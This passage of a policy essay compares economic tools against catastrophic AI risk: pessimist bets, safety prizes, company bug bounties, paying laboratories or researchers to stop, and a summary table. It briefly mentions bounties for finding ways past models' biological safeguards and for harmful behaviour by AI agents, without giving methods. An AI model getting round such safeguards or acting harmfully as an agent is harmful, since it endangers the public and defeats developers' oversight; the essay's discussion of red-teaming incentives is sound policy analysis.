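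Another substitute is a bet that pays the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Because he was paid first, Yudkowsky can spend the money even if he turns out to be right.

Such loans give a rough idea of what people believe. If $100 invested safely would grow to about $129 over those 13 years, a borrower who thinks the chance of survival is below about 65 per cent expects to come out ahead on average. But the terms also depend on how impatient he is and whether the lender trusts him to repay. A government couldn't set a tax from a few bets like this. An extinction bounty avoids the problem because it pays out before any disaster.

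### Rewards for safety research

Prizes reward people for making AI safer instead of punishing dangerous work. A method that cut the imagined laboratory's risk by 90 per cent would be worth about $74 billion to the world for a single run, far more than even a $1 billion prize. The government or a charity would pay the researcher who found it, and judges would have to decide whether it worked.

Weil's *The limits of liability* explains why punishment is a poor way to get safety research done. A company that discovers a safety method bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, because it can't easily stop its rivals from copying the method. Fines and damages don't change that, but a prize does because it pays the company for the discovery.

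Judges can test a method only on models that exist, and it might fail on a more powerful one. A prize also doesn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model in the meantime. If the method made investors more confident, laboratories might train more models. With ten times as many runs, each at a tenth of the old risk, the total risk would be about the same as before.

AI companies already pay small rewards for flaws in their own models. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 review, gives these figures:

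| Company | What earns a reward | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Harmful behaviour by AI agents | $250 on average over three months |
| OpenAI | A way past all its biological safeguards | $25,000 |
| Anthropic | New ways past its safeguards on biological weapons | Up to $35,000 |
| Google | Serious security flaws, including harmful actions by its AI | Up to $20,000 |

OpenAI's programme for agents had rewarded only six reports since July 2025. The reviewer thinks this is probably because the systems are already fairly robust, but notes that outsiders can't check, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or rejects. The programmes for biological risks accept only approved participants, who must sign confidentiality agreements.

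The preferred design in a 2023 study of AI safety bounties for the research organization Rethink Priorities was to have an independent body set the tests and pay up to $1 million for evidence of dangerous behaviour. This would prevent AI companies from rejecting embarrassing findings. The study also warned that inviting the public to provoke dangerous behaviour could become too risky as models improve.

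A bug bounty would come too late to prevent the imagined laboratory's training run, because outsiders need a finished model to test. It might prevent the smaller accident if someone found the flaw first. Bug bounties are also cheap and need no new law, so there is little reason to wait for a bigger scheme before improving them.

### Paying laboratories to stop

The laboratory in the example would give up the run for slightly more than $1 billion. If everyone alive shared the cost, each person would pay about 12 cents to avoid an expected loss of $10. The big advantages of a payment over a fine are that it works on people who couldn't afford the fine and in countries whose courts would never enforce one, because a laboratory there could still accept the offer.

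Somebody would have to raise the money, and because everyone on Earth would benefit, each government has a reason to let another one pay. The cost would also rise quickly, because the fund would have to pay every laboratory that could replace one that stopped. If a rival trains a similar model to win the first laboratory's customers, the payment has achieved nothing. A 1 per cent levy on the $380 billion that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent on AI in 2025 would raise $3.8 billion, enough for three laboratories like the imagined one. But the largest companies expect far more than $1 billion from AI and would want far more to stop.

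The payer would also have to verify that the laboratory was not training the model, which is harder than proving that it was. A laboratory could take the money, train the model in secret and end up with $2 billion. To prevent this, the contract could require the laboratory to hand over its chips or let inspectors monitor them, and the fund could pay in yearly instalments that end if training resumes. The contract could also promise a reward to any employee who proves a breach. Even then, the fund might pay for pauses that would have happened anyway. Anthropic, for example, postponed its training run in November 2026 without being paid to do so.

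The most serious problem with paying laboratories to stop is that people might enter the field to collect the money. Suppose a fund of $10 billion offers ten laboratories $1 billion each, and a new company can make itself look like a credible threat for $200 million. New companies will keep entering as long as they expect to receive more than they spend. If the fund divides its money equally, this continues until there are 50 laboratories, each receiving $200 million. By then the original ten have lost most of their payment, so they go back to training models for $1 billion in profit.

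Something similar happened with HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that is a waste product of making a coolant. A United Nations programme gave factories carbon credits for destroying the gas, and the credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy it. Investigators found signs that some factories were producing extra gas to earn credits for destroying it. In 2013 the European Union stopped accepting those credits.

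The fund could limit payments to laboratories that existed before the scheme was announced, and an extinction bounty law could fine newcomers for starting. The payments would then encourage existing laboratories to leave the field without encouraging anyone to enter it. The rule would fail if people expected a second round of payments, so the government would have to convince them that there would never be one.

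Paying individual researchers to leave might save the fund little. If the 1,000 employees would each earn $200,000 a year less elsewhere, the fund could make up the difference for $200 million a year. But the laboratory could respond with raises or replacements, as it could to a fine. Since the run is worth $1 million per employee, the fund might have to spend nearly $1 billion. Students might also train for frontier work knowing that someone would pay them to leave.

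Paying researchers to do other work may be easier than paying them to stop. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, to make them less tempted to sell their skills to other governments. The centre could check that the projects were making progress. A similar fund could hire frontier AI researchers to work on safety, and their new employers would notice if they stopped coming to work.

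### Using several tools together

Extinction Bounties compares these tools and concludes that they complement each other. In its preferred combination, licences set the rules, bounties enforce them, insurers monitor their clients and prizes pay for safety research. The table compares the tools as they would apply to the imagined laboratory.

| Tool | What triggers payment | Who pays whom | What someone must verify | Does it work before a catastrophe? |
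|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction bounty | A forbidden run | Employees or insurers pay the informant | That the run took place | Yes, if someone reports it |
| Ordinary damages | An accident | Laboratory pays victims | Harm and usually fault | Barely, since extinction costs nothing |
| Punitive damages | A smaller accident | Laboratory or insurer pays victims | The accident and the larger risk | Yes, if smaller accidents are likely |
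| Tax | A training run | Laboratory pays the government | Size or danger of the run | Yes, if the run isn't secret |
| Permits | A planned run | Laboratory pays the government or another permit holder | Computing power used | Yes, if the limit is low enough |
| Catastrophe bond | A specified accident | Investors pay victims | That the accident happened | A little, through higher interest |
| Prediction market | A specified event | Losing traders pay winning traders | That the event happened | Only as a source of information |
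| Safety prize | A useful discovery | Government or charity pays the researcher | That the method works | Yes, but it doesn't stop the run |
| Bug bounty | A flaw in a model | Company pays the finder | That the flaw is real | Only once the model exists |
| Payment to stop | A period without training | Government or charity pays the laboratory or its staff | That no run took place | Yes, while the payments last |

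As the website says, ordinary liability insurance pays only after a disaster, whereas a bounty can be paid once someone breaks a rule. But the website leaves out Weil's version, which requires a laboratory to buy insurance before training starts. It also argues that taxes and pledges that share future AI profits come too late to deter anyone, but leaves out a tax on the training run itself, which would not have that weakness.

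The best tool depends largely on who is doing the work and how much is known about the danger. A large public company can't easily hide from the tax authorities, so a tax or a licence could restrain it without rewards for informants. If lawmakers can't agree that a model is dangerous enough to ban, strict liability still makes its developer pay for accidents, and the developer may know more about the risk than the lawmakers do. Prizes are better at producing safety methods, and payments can reach researchers in countries that refuse to fine them. An extinction bounty has the clearest advantage when a laboratory is secretly breaking a ban and has harmed nobody yet, because there is no victim who could sue, no tax return to audit and no finished model for outsiders to test.

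Combining the tools can also create conflicting incentives. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw might earn $35,000 from a bug bounty by reporting it straight away, or $10 million from an informant reward by saving it as evidence of a later violation. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by letting her report the flaw early without losing her claim to the larger reward.
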